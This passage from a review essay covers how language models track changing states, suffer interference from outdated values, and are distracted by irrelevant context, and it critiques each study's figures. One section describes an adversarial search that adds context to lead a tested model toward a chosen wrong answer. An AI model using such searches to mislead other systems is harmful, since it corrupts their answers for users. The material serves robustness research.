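Li, Guo and Andreas looked for those methods inside small language models that they had trained to give the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. They found no sign that the models worked through the rearrangements one by one. Some models combined neighboring rearrangements in rounds, as described above. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then combined rearrangements in a similar way to choose among the rest.

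Both methods worked almost perfectly up to about the length of the training sequences, then accuracy dropped steeply. In models that started with the odd-or-even check, there was a range of lengths at which the full arrangement was wrong but its parity was still correct. These models also did worse on longer sequences overall. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

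*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied such situations in existing models, mainly CodeLlama 13B. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, followed by a series of changes in which objects are added, removed or moved, and ends with a question about what one box contains. Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity just before its answer. The classifiers identified whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy stayed below 30% for identifying which box each mentioned object was in, compared with about 12% for guessing.

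The model therefore seems to collect the relevant facts once the question makes clear which box matters, rather than keep an inventory of all the boxes as it reads. It also does not appear to go through that box's earlier contents in order. Tang and colleagues looked for those contents in successive layers and found no sign of one state following another.

The way the model handles removals leads to predictable mistakes. It marks the removed object with a kind of tag that makes the object less likely to appear in the answer, but the tag does not depend on which box the object came from. The original test could not reveal this, because each object occurred in only one box and removing it everywhere gave the right answer. Tang and colleagues worked out three situations in which the method should fail, and tested them on CodeLlama 13B and the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The last two columns show how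 often the object was wrongly missing from the answer:

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removal names a box that does not hold the object | The hat is in box 3. Remove the hat from box 0. What is in box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from box 0. What is in box 3? | 56% | 27% |
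| The object comes back | Remove the peach from box 1. Put the peach in box 0. What is in box 0? | 62% | 1% |

To test whether the tag was responsible, they erased it in the cases that had gone wrong. In the first two situations, this restored the missing object 59% to 74% of the time. When the object came back, erasing the tag worked less often, in 24% of cases for CodeLlama and 50% for Llama, probably because the model must also determine which event came last. Llama had very few such failures to repair. Llama was also less prone to all three faults, so the exact rates are unlikely to carry over to newer systems.

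The box problems contain no numbers, so they can't show how models add up points, but the finding may also help explain the WMIP results. If a model gathers all of Leo's gains and losses in a single pass, only after the question appears, each extra one is another item to find and add correctly. Accuracy on the main WMIP items fits this explanation: it was 52.4% when the person in question had one update and 18.2% when they had four or more. Hou and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity, so the explanation is still a guess.

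### States that never appear in the text

In all these tests, the prompt gives the starting state, so a model can recompute the answer from the beginning. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes that possibility. It tests whether a model can retain information it has never written down, an ability the paper calls latent state persistence.

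In their simplest test, the prompt tells the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. The experimenters then ask, in separate conversations, whether the number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each. A model that had really settled on a number would say yes to exactly one of the ten possibilities, so its rates of answering yes should satisfy:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

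For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, so they almost always said no. When models did say yes, they usually did so for 7, a number that people also favor. A sum close to 1 is weak evidence of a hidden choice, since one version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers but 2.18 with three and almost zero with 20 or more. A model retains only the text between calls, so a number it never wrote down has no obvious place to be stored.

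In a harder test, which resembles a magic trick, the model has to think of four numbers, duplicate the list, and then move and discard entries, setting one aside early on. The steps guarantee that the last number left matches the one set aside. Without writing out their steps, most models gave matching numbers in fewer than 6% of trials, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, did so in 26%. Models trained to reason at length before answering often did far better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every trial and o3-mini in 96.7%, although o4-mini succeeded in only 36%. Huang and colleagues regard this success as a way around the problem, since the model can record its numbers in its reasoning text.

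Their third test is less convincing. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of runs. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told the model the object at every step, and also supplied the correct rankings, it still avoided contradictions in only 27.5% of runs. Much of the difficulty must have another cause, since the model no longer had anything to remember.

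### Reasoning models on longer changes of state

None of the WMIP models ran in a reasoning mode, so the closest evidence on recent reasoning models comes from a different kind of test. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), a language model simulates a software environment by predicting the feedback an action would produce and the environment's resulting configuration. Seven models ran with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

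The models predicted the configuration correctly 99% to 100% of the time when the action left the environment unchanged, but only 19% to 25% of the time when it changed something. WMIP showed a similar gap between unchanged and changed scores, but the models here are much stronger and could reason before answering.

However, the comparison is loose. A model that merely repeats the old configuration gets every unchanged case right, so near-perfect scores on those cases are little evidence of tracking. Predicting a new configuration also requires knowing what the action does, and a model could get that wrong without losing track of any value. A fairer test of reasoning models would state the effect of every update, as WMIP does, and then lengthen the list of updates until written working began to fail.

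## Interference from outdated information

In the score-keeping tests, a model had to compute a value that the text never stated. Many records do state the current value, but they also keep every earlier one. A patient's chart might give a blood pressure of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A model can report the latest reading without arithmetic by picking it out from similar entries, but language models get worse at this as the number of outdated entries grows.

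Proactive interference occurs when earlier, outdated information disrupts the recall of newer information. In the standard experiment, people learn to pair a cue with one word and later with another, such as "art" with "Braque" and then with "Pollock". When they try to recall the newer word, the older one interferes. The opposite effect, in which the newer word disrupts recall of the older one, is called retroactive interference.

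Wickens showed in 1970 that proactive interference builds up over lists of similar material and drops when the category changes. Kane and Engle later linked susceptibility to this interference with people's working-memory capacity, so some researchers also treat resistance to interference as a measure of working memory in language models.

### A stream of overwritten values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned the experiment into a test called PI-LLM. The prompt names the categories, or keys, that the model has to track. It then gives a long stream of pairs such as "tools: plunger" and finally asks for the current value of each key. In this small example, three keys receive four values each:

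| | Visual art | Tools | Landform |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | Braque | hook remover | moraine |
| Second value | Pollock | plunger | plain |
| Third value | Basquiat | ruler | valley |
| Last value | seascape | hammer | dune |

The model receives the twelve pairs as one shuffled list, and the correct answers are seascape, hammer and dune. The main experiment uses 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each. With 400 values per key, the prompt contains 18,400 pairs, of which 18,354 are outdated. The score is the share of the 46 final values that the model reports correctly.

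Other long-context tests, including OpenAI's MRCR and DeepMind's Michelangelo, contain several similar targets. Wang and Sun object that these tests become harder mainly by getting longer. A model that fails may not have found the right passage, or may have found several candidates and picked the wrong one. PI-LLM is meant to isolate the second kind of failure by always requiring the last value.

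However, the model still has to search some of the stream. When 46 keys are fully shuffled, their last values are scattered, and a simple probability calculation shows that the model must go back about 200 pairs from the end, on average, to find all of them.

### How accuracy falls and which errors follow

The 35 models and model variants in the main comparison date from May 2025 or earlier. Their accuracy fell in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

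accuracy ≈ a − b × log(updates per key)

Each doubling of the number of updates therefore lowers a model's accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, whether from 3 to 6 or from 200 to 400. The slope b differs between models. Models with 50 to 150 billion parameters started near perfect accuracy, and all but one fell to about 0% by 400 updates. Larger models declined more slowly and still had fairly high accuracy at that point, so their fall "toward zero" is an extrapolation.

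The wrong answers also changed as the number of updates grew. With few updates, they were usually values from just before the final one. As updates increased, models gave older and older values. At the highest numbers of updates, many wrong answers were values from the very start of the stream, and models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in it.

### The same length with fewer questions

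More updates also make the prompt longer, so length alone might explain the decline. To test this, Wang and Sun kept the stream at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each and varied only how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two keys, but was right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46.

In a companion experiment, the stream contained only the keys that the model had to report, so the prompt got longer as the number of keys increased. The accuracy curves were nearly identical in the two experiments. Extra text about the other keys therefore made little difference, which is good evidence against length as the main cause.

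Interference from a key's own outdated values can't explain the collapse by itself. Each of the two keys that Llama reported correctly had at least 124 outdated values in the prompt, and each key has just as many when the model has to report all 46.

Wang and Sun suggest that all the tracked keys draw on one limited resource. Alternatively, errors may spread within a reply. A model writes its 46 answers one after another, and after giving several outdated values it may keep giving them, much as Gemma drifted to the 1-back rule after its own mistakes. Asking about each key in a separate prompt would help distinguish these explanations. The main experiment always asked about all 46 keys, so its curve combines the effects of outdated values and a long list of questions.

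### The Interference Endurance Score

To compare models, Wang and Sun define an Interference Endurance Score (IES). It is the area under a model's accuracy curve, with the number of updates n on a logarithmic scale:

IES = ∫ accuracy(n) d(log n), from n = 3 to n = 400

The published scores run from 0 to 1, so readers can interpret a score as average accuracy across a logarithmic range of updates, where the interval from 3 to 6 has the same weight as the interval from 200 to 400.

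In a regression on 30 models, larger models scored higher, but the size of the context window had no detectable effect (p = 0.89). Model size was coarsely grouped into four classes: up to 15 billion parameters, 15 to 50, 50 to 150, and above 150. Each step up added about 0.10 to the score (95% interval 0.03 to 0.17; p = 0.005). Together, model size and context window explained 26% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.26).

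Some of the model sizes are guesses. Wang and Sun write that they restricted the analysis to open models, whose parameter counts are public, but only 19 of the models they list are both open and non-reasoning. They reach a total of 30 only by including closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A newer study, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026), found no reliable relation between model size and this kind of interference. It used a similar stream and score for 39 models, and size explained only 6% of the variation (p = 0.14). Its model sizes are even less certain, since it lists GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each.

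### First values and latest values

Chattaraj and Raj also measured retroactive interference. They used 46 categories with 3 to 300 values each and asked for either the first or the latest value of every category. The stream of values was the same in both conditions, so any difference in results comes from the question.

With three values per category, the models averaged 94% correct on both first and latest values. With 300, they got 25% of first values and 3% of latest values right. All 39 models scored higher overall on first values. People usually show the opposite pattern in experiments of this type, with new material disrupting recall of old material more than the reverse.

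The first values may have been easier for the models to retrieve simply because of where they appear in the prompt. As described, the stream consists of 46 initial pairs followed by the updates. If so, all the first values are together at the top of the prompt, while the latest ones are scattered among outdated pairs near the end. The two questions would then differ in search difficulty as well as in the direction of interference. A fairer comparison would put the latest values together in a block at the end.

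Chattaraj and Raj conclude that the two kinds of interference have separate mechanisms, partly because of the errors:

| Error | Asked for first value | Asked for latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Value that never appeared | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

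The paper describes failures on first values as passive and failures on latest values as active intrusions. The two main rows of the table each show a difference of about ten points, which is fairly weak support for two mechanisms. The paper also acknowledges that its behavioral data cannot rule out two bottlenecks in a single process.

Their errors differ from those in PI-LLM in two ways. Invented values were very rare, whereas Wang and Sun saw them increase at high loads. The outdated answers also shifted in a different direction as load increased. At three values per category they came mostly from the beginning of the stream, but at higher loads their average position approached the middle, which is what random picking among the old values would produce. So neither the early bias nor PI-LLM's drift towards older values is firmly established.

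### Reasoning models and newer models

Wang and Sun left reasoning models out of the regression because these models often took more than 200 seconds per task, and most of their tests did not finish. In four smaller tests, they compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of a model. The reasoning version did no better in three of these tests, but it did do better for Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, whose ordinary version was the weakest of the four.

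A later version of the paper, for a workshop at the 2026 AAAI conference, uses the same data. In it, Wang and Sun say that the reasoning models had an unlimited reasoning budget, but according to a figure caption, these models ran only up to about 100 updates because their reasoning overflowed the output. The evidence therefore covers moderate loads and is little help in judging whether a reasoning model with enough room could work through a long stream of updates.

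Elsewhere, the later version makes slightly more cautious claims. It calls interference "among the primary factors" limiting retrieval, while the earlier version called it the principal factor. It also leaves open whether errors change continuously or in distinct phases.

Chattaraj and Raj tested more recent systems, with a maximum possible score of about 188:

| Model | Score for first values | Score for latest values |
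|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o3 | 185.8 | 76.0 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5's score for latest values corresponds to an average accuracy of about 91% across the logarithmic range, so not every model declines steeply. This result also casts doubt on Wang and Sun's suggestion that weak resistance to interference is inherent in the transformer design. Newer models have since replaced both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

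The low scores of the reasoning models need more caution. Both o1 and o4-mini score 22.0, exactly what a model would get with 100% at three values per category and 0% at every higher load, if straight lines join the points. Complete failure at just ten values per category looks more like an output limit or a scoring fault than interference, especially since o1 could recall first values almost perfectly at every load.

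Other figures are odd too. GPT-5 shares the top score for first values, but its accuracy with 300 values was only 38%, which should limit its score to about 182 even with perfect accuracy at every lower load. Five models score exactly 162.5 for first values. The broad decline is probably real, since PI-LLM found it independently, but the ranking of individual models may be unreliable.

### A memory limit or a crowded search

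Wang and Sun interpret the decline as a working-memory limit, noting that more updates, more keys and longer values all reduce accuracy, as if each used up the same resource. But the results for longer values have a simpler explanation. The prompt asks for the exact string, so longer answers offer more chances for a mistake. With 20 updates per key, accuracy fell below 40% for every model when each value was ten words joined together, and below 5% with forty words. A model that got each word right 93% of the time, independently, would reproduce only about 5% of forty-word strings without error.

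The order of the updates also matters. When Wang and Sun presented them in a strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed near perfect until the number of updates reached a threshold, which differed between models, and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. They interpret this as a hard capacity limit. But if each outdated value used up part of a limited resource, the resource should run down in much the same way in either order. The gradual, log-linear decline seems to depend on the shuffled layout, so it isn't a general law of interference.

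Averages may also hide abrupt failures in the shuffled version. Chattaraj and Raj report that with 200 or more values per category, the same model could score above 85% in one session and below 5% in another. An average of 30% could mean that a model was nearly perfect in about a third of sessions. The answers in a session seem to succeed or fail together, which would fit with errors spreading within a reply.

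The comparison with people is weak. Wang and Sun contrast the steady decline in models with human accuracy, which levels off after a certain amount of interference. They take the human result from Oberauer and Vockenberg's 2009 work on memory updating and report no human results on their own streams. Participants in the human studies also have to hold items in mind, whereas a person given PI-LLM as a printed list could read up from the bottom to find the latest values.

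The alternative is that models have trouble selecting among similar items in a text they can still see. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, offers a very simple version of this account. If the model's attention gave equal weight to all n values of a key, the chance of retrieving the latest would be:

P(latest value) = 1/n

This explanation predicts 33% accuracy with three values, far below the 94% average that Chattaraj and Raj found. It also doesn't predict a straight line against log n, the pattern Xie uses it to explain. Models evidently use the order of the updates, at least when there are few of them. A better explanation would have to account for how the order becomes less useful to them as similar entries accumulate.

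Gong's n-back experiments traced errors in smaller models to interference from other letters, which suggests what such an account might look like. But the n-back task differs from PI-LLM, and the explanations Chattaraj and Raj propose for their own results have not been tested by examining the models' internals.

For now, "working-memory limit" explains little more than "retrieval among similar items". It would explain more if it correctly predicted results on other tests, such as models with a high endurance score also doing well on n-back at high loads. Wang and Sun gave their models no other working-memory test. Chattaraj and Raj found a correlation of only 0.21 between scores for first and latest values, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.49. This is weaker than a single capacity should produce, but 39 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

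### Attempts to reduce the interference

People can partly discard information when an experimenter tells them to forget it. Wang and Sun tested whether models can do the same by inserting an instruction late in the stream to forget all previous updates to a key. At 100 updates, this improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction, so the instruction may have drawn the models' attention to values they were supposed to forget.

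Telling models to focus on the coming updates, or that a new session was starting, also helped little. Asking them first which part of the text mattered did not help either. They could identify the end of the text as the place to find the answer and still give an outdated value. This makes it less likely that the errors came simply from misunderstanding the question, although a model can describe a task correctly without carrying it out.

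Wang and Sun got much better results by interrupting the stream of updates with a fake exchange. They inserted a question about the current values, an invented reply and a new request, then continued with the remaining updates. This made the earlier updates look like part of a finished task. With 150 updates per key, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well as it normally did with 30 to 45. The method makes the model disregard everything before the break, so it is unsuitable when some of that information is still needed.

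Asking about fewer keys at a time avoids this problem. That change alone raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from below 5% to nearly 100%, with the full stream still in the prompt.

In conversation, a model often has to disregard some information and retain the rest. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this selective forgetting with 2,000 dialogues in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* Models did well without interfering information but struggled when it was present. Those that remembered better without interference were not correspondingly better at forgetting, so an ordinary memory score would be a poor guide to selective forgetting.

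Xie instead changes the model itself. The proposed system, SleepGate, takes its inspiration from the idea that sleep weakens some memories and strengthens others. One component marks an entry as outdated when a similar one follows it. A small network, the forgetting gate, then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the system adds a bias to the entry's attention score:

bias = 5 × ln(r)

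An entry with r = 0.01 gets a bias of about −23, which reduces its attention weight relative to an entry with no bias by a factor of about ten billion. The entry stays in memory but has almost no influence.

Xie tested the idea on a tiny transformer with 793,000 parameters, which had to report the latest value of a single key:

| Values given for the key | SleepGate correct | SleepGate gave an outdated value | Ordinary transformer correct |
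|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 62.0% | 2.5% |

The ordinary transformer got only 8% right even when there was one value and nothing to interfere with it. It had evidently not learned the basic task, so its low scores at higher loads are poor evidence of interference. The training also differed, because SleepGate received labels showing which entries were outdated.

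SleepGate fails well within the range that PI-LLM covers. Xie derives a theoretical accuracy that does not depend on the number of updates if the gate correctly identifies outdated entries, but measured accuracy fell to 16.5% with 30 values. The more plausible of two proposed reasons is that the gate can no longer tell so many similar entries apart, which would mean that SleepGate has the same difficulty as the models it is meant to help. The other is that the 29 suppressed entries together still attract too much attention, but with a bias of −23, their combined weight would be negligible unless the model's unadjusted attention already favored them enormously.

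## Distraction by irrelevant context

The outdated values in the previous tests had at least been correct at some point. Prompts also contain text that never had any bearing on the question, such as a web page about another subject or a stray detail in a story. An invented arithmetic problem shows how such text can cause errors:

Nina fills 4 boxes with 6 jars each and gives 5 jars away. How many jars does she have left?

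The answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19. If the problem also mentions that three of the jars have blue lids, the answer is still 19. The extra sentence is a distractor, material in the prompt that should not affect the answer. A model that answers 16 has probably subtracted those three jars. A model that answers 24 has ignored the five jars Nina gave away, a mistake unrelated to the lids. The condition contrast is accuracy without the distractor minus accuracy with it.

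### From one added sentence to matched fillers

In 2023, Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC, the first controlled test of this kind for language models. It adds one irrelevant sentence to problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the added sentence notably lowered accuracy, but also that GSM-IC used only short chains of reasoning and never varied the number of distractors. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark of altered math problems, notes that solved examples and further training often failed to make models robust.

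GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of GSM8K problems, introduced a subtler distractor. In its GSM-NoOp set, the added clause seems relevant but requires no operation, much like the blue lids. A drop in accuracy could come from the clause's apparent relevance, the added length, or the extra number the clause usually contains.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses two kinds of filler to separate the effects of extra text, a stray number and what a GSM-NoOp clause seems to imply. One filler repeats the number from the GSM-NoOp clause in a merely descriptive phrase, and the other contains no digits. The filler with a number lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when models answered directly and by 5.2 points when they wrote out their steps. The GSM-NoOp clauses lowered accuracy about 1.5 times as much for direct answers and twice as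 much for written-out steps, or roughly 10 points in both cases. The filler without digits had no detectable effect. The stray number therefore accounted for half to two-thirds of the loss, and the rest came from what the clause seemed to imply.

Some newer open models handle irrelevant material in math problems well, while others do not. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) raised the number of distractors from 1 to 50. Accuracy fell from 74.5% to 44.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.5% to 80.0% for Qwen3 4B. For Qwen3 14B it fell only from 92.5% to 91.0%, which is within the margin of error.

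### Distractors built into a reasoning graph

Yang and colleagues wanted to see where a solution goes wrong, so they built GSM-DC, whose problems a program generates from a graph. Each node in the graph is a quantity, and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The program first fixes the path that leads to the answer, then attaches extra nodes that are not on it, and finally turns everything into sentences. In one of their examples, the question is how many meat markets the Arts Campus has:

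| Quantity | Rule | Value | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T&T supermarkets, Arts Campus | given | 3 | yes |
| Zion markets, Science Park | 1 more than the T&T supermarkets above | 4 | yes |
| Meat markets, Arts Campus | 4 times the Zion markets | 16 | yes |
| T&T supermarkets, Engineering Campus | given | 4 | no |
| Seafood supermarkets, Arts Campus | sum of the three needed quantities | 23 | no |

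GSM-DC keeps the numbers small by using only the remainder after division by 5, so the final answer is 1. A program then scores the model's written steps in two ways. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that use every required dependency and no irrelevant quantity. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct.

Six models attempted problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, step accuracy fell from 43% to 19% for Grok 3 Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1 as the number of distractors rose from 1 to 15. The share of correct final answers fell less. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the answer format, which the models had learned from five solved examples. Guessing may also have helped, since there are only five possible answers.

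The low starting points suggest that the test measures more than distraction. GPT-4.1 can do five steps of simple arithmetic more than 26% of the time, so the strict rules for written solutions probably lowered its score a lot. GSM-DC also has no filler condition to control for length.

Yang and colleagues report that the error rate follows a power law in the number of distractors m, with an exponent that grows with the number of steps:

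error rate ∝ m^δ

The reported δ for Grok 3 Beta is about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. The five-step figure does not fit the reported results. The error rate rises from 57% with one distractor to 81% with 15, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would push the error rate above 100% by the fourth distractor. Distractors may well do more harm in longer problems, but this formula is poor evidence for it.

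The training experiments are more informative. Yang and colleagues trained copies of one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, varying only the distractors. The table shows step accuracy:

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% | 13.2% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% | 6.9% |
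| Medium number | 65.8% | 69.4% | 7.2% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% | 18.6% |
| Mixture | 73.2% | 78.1% | 15.3% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracting problems without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Models trained with only a few distractors did worse than the model trained on clean problems, both on clean problems and on longer ones. No method did well on problems longer than those in training. Yang and colleagues raised the best result on these from 18.6% to 24.2% by generating several candidate steps at a time and having a second model choose among them.

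Distractors may also cause arithmetic errors. When the model trained on clean problems followed the right path on problems with distractors, it still made a calculation error in about 13% of its solutions, compared with 2% for the model trained on a mixture of distractors. The first model might just be worse at arithmetic, however, and error rates on clean problems would help to check this.

### Searching for the most damaging text

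*Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for distractors that make a particular model fail, whereas GSM-DC adds them without regard to how difficult they are for the model. The paper was later retitled *Adaptive Distraction*.

The search starts from a multiple-choice question. A second language model, the proxy, sees the question, the right answer and one of the wrong answers, and adds context intended to lead the tested model towards the wrong one. The software discards additions that change the meaning of the question or make it too long. The tested model then answers several times, and the share of correct answers, r, determines how promising the altered question is:

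value = exp(2 / r) ÷ depth

Depth is the number of rounds of additions so far. At the same depth, a question the model gets right half the time has a value of about 55, compared with 7 for one it always gets right. The search keeps adding context to the question with the highest value and succeeds when the model gives no correct answers.

On a sample of questions from four benchmarks, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 84.3% to 32.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 49.5%, and GPT-4o mini lowest, at 18.5%. Accuracy fell far less without the search. It averaged 77.4% when the additions came from a single prompt to the proxy, and 75.7% when the questions were only made wordier.

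The search keeps only the additions that make the model fail, so the large drop measures how badly such a search can mislead a model, not how often ordinary irrelevant text does. The proxy also targets a specific wrong answer, so some of its additions may be closer to misleading hints than to neutral background.

Telling the models to focus on the essential information changed accuracy by only −1.3 to +2.6 points. Training worked much better. Huang and colleagues used about 1,200 pairs of right and wrong answers to teach three small models to prefer the right one, and Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on altered questions rose from 19.5% to 68.0%. The model had probably not just learned new facts, because it still missed 82% of the unaltered questions it had missed before training. But the test questions came from the same search as the training questions, so the gain may not extend to other distractors.

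### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

A distractor could do harm by strengthening a wrong answer or by weakening the right one. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines this inside five open models, using text that neither supports nor contradicts the answer. In its running example, the model must complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." in front lowers the raw score of "Berlin" by 1.1 on a logarithmic scale. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator." lowers it by 0.2.

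No other capital is competing with Berlin, so something else must explain the fall in its score. Kukreja and colleagues first checked whether the model had lost its information about Germany, but the internal activity at the word "Germany" carried the related facts just as strongly as before. The attention heads that select an answer of the right type also gave little weight to the sentence about computers.

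They then ranked all the attention heads by an intrusion score:

intrusion score = average of (attention to the irrelevant text × loss of support for the right answer)

A head's loss is the drop in its direct contribution to the right answer's score, or zero if the contribution rises. Kukreja and colleagues call the top-ranked heads intrusion heads. They split each head's output into a part from the irrelevant text and a part from the rest of the prompt. The first part raised the scores of words like "computers" but hardly lowered the score of "Berlin". Most of the lost support came from the second part, because the heads now contributed less from the question itself.

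This makes sense because a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so any weight on the sentence about computers is unavailable for the question. If 40% of a head's attention is on irrelevant text, blocking that text multiplies the contribution of everything else by 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, provided the head's inputs stay the same.

Kukreja and colleagues tested the idea by blocking about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added context. They chose the heads using simple factual questions and blocked the same ones in four other tasks. This restored 57% of the lost accuracy on GSM-DC, 59% on GSM-IC, 49% on a question-answering task with extra Wikipedia paragraphs, and 63% on a medical one with extra abstracts. Blocking 20 heads, including some that also attend to useful evidence, restored only about 31% on average.

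The intervention supports the causal account, and its success on four tasks suggests that different inert distractors impair performance partly through the same components. However, someone has to specify which part of the prompt the heads should ignore, so it isn't a general filter. The main tests used four base models with around 7 billion parameters, which had not received the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

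### Answer flips behind a steady average

Average accuracy can hide how much irrelevant text changes a model's answers. Large recent models often seem immune to such text when average accuracy is the only measure. If irrelevant text turns 8 of 100 answers from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point, although 15 answers have changed. Users who asked one of those eight questions would have received a correct answer without the irrelevant text.

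Counting changed answers in a single pair of runs would exaggerate the effect. A model that gets a question right half the time will often change its answer between two identical prompts. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, therefore asked each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it. For each question i, they calculated the change in the share of correct answers:

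Δᵢ = share correct with irrelevant text − share correct without it

The average of Δᵢ is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add two measures in which gains do not cancel losses. Instability is the average of |Δᵢ|, the size of the change in either direction. Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the 10% of questions that suffer most. If accuracy on each of the 15 changed questions in the example switches between 0% and 100%, overall accuracy falls by 1 point, instability is 15 points and worst-tail degradation is 80 points, because eight of the ten worst questions fall from 100% to 0%. Random variation inflates both measures, so Zhang and colleagues estimate how large they would be with no added text and subtract the result.

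The irrelevant text consisted of made-up words, random strings of three to eight letters, about 10,000 tokens in all. The models answered without reasoning first or with the lowest setting available. The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
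|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy did not change, but its chance of a correct answer fell by almost 20 points in the worst-affected tenth of questions. Across four benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability (13.6 points) and Mistral Large 3 had the highest worst-tail degradation (53.2), both on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

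Small values need some caution because the correction evidently subtracts too much in some cases. Instability can never be smaller than the change in average accuracy, but for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA the corrected figure is 1.2 while accuracy fell by 2.1. Zhang and colleagues present the correction as an adjustment for average noise, not as an unbiased estimate.

It is hard to predict which questions irrelevant context will affect. The correlation between models in Δᵢ was 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so when one model starts to miss a question, other models are no more likely to start missing it. Ambiguous wording did not predict the changes either. Results changed more on questions where a model was already unsure, but the link was modest (a rank correlation of 0.21), and the model's uncertainty did not predict whether the change would help or hurt.

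This is compatible with *Breaking Focus*, even though its search had the same outcome for any two models, making both fail or neither, on about 82% of questions, compared with about half expected by chance. A targeted search can fail to mislead every model on very easy questions, while random strings change whichever answers were already close to changing in a particular model.

Even ten tokens of made-up words changed some answers. Longer texts generally had larger effects, and they affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by ten tokens were almost uncorrelated with those caused by 10,000 tokens (r = 0.08).

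Writing out its reasoning before answering MMLU-Pro questions reduced GPT-4.1's instability from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. But raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, the added text rarely caused GPT-5.4 to make calculation errors, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

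A model could score higher on a benchmark and still become less stable. Training the base version of Gemma 4 12B to be an assistant raised its accuracy on MMLU, an older benchmark, from 58.5% to 78.5%, but also raised its worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7.

### Text that looks like an instruction

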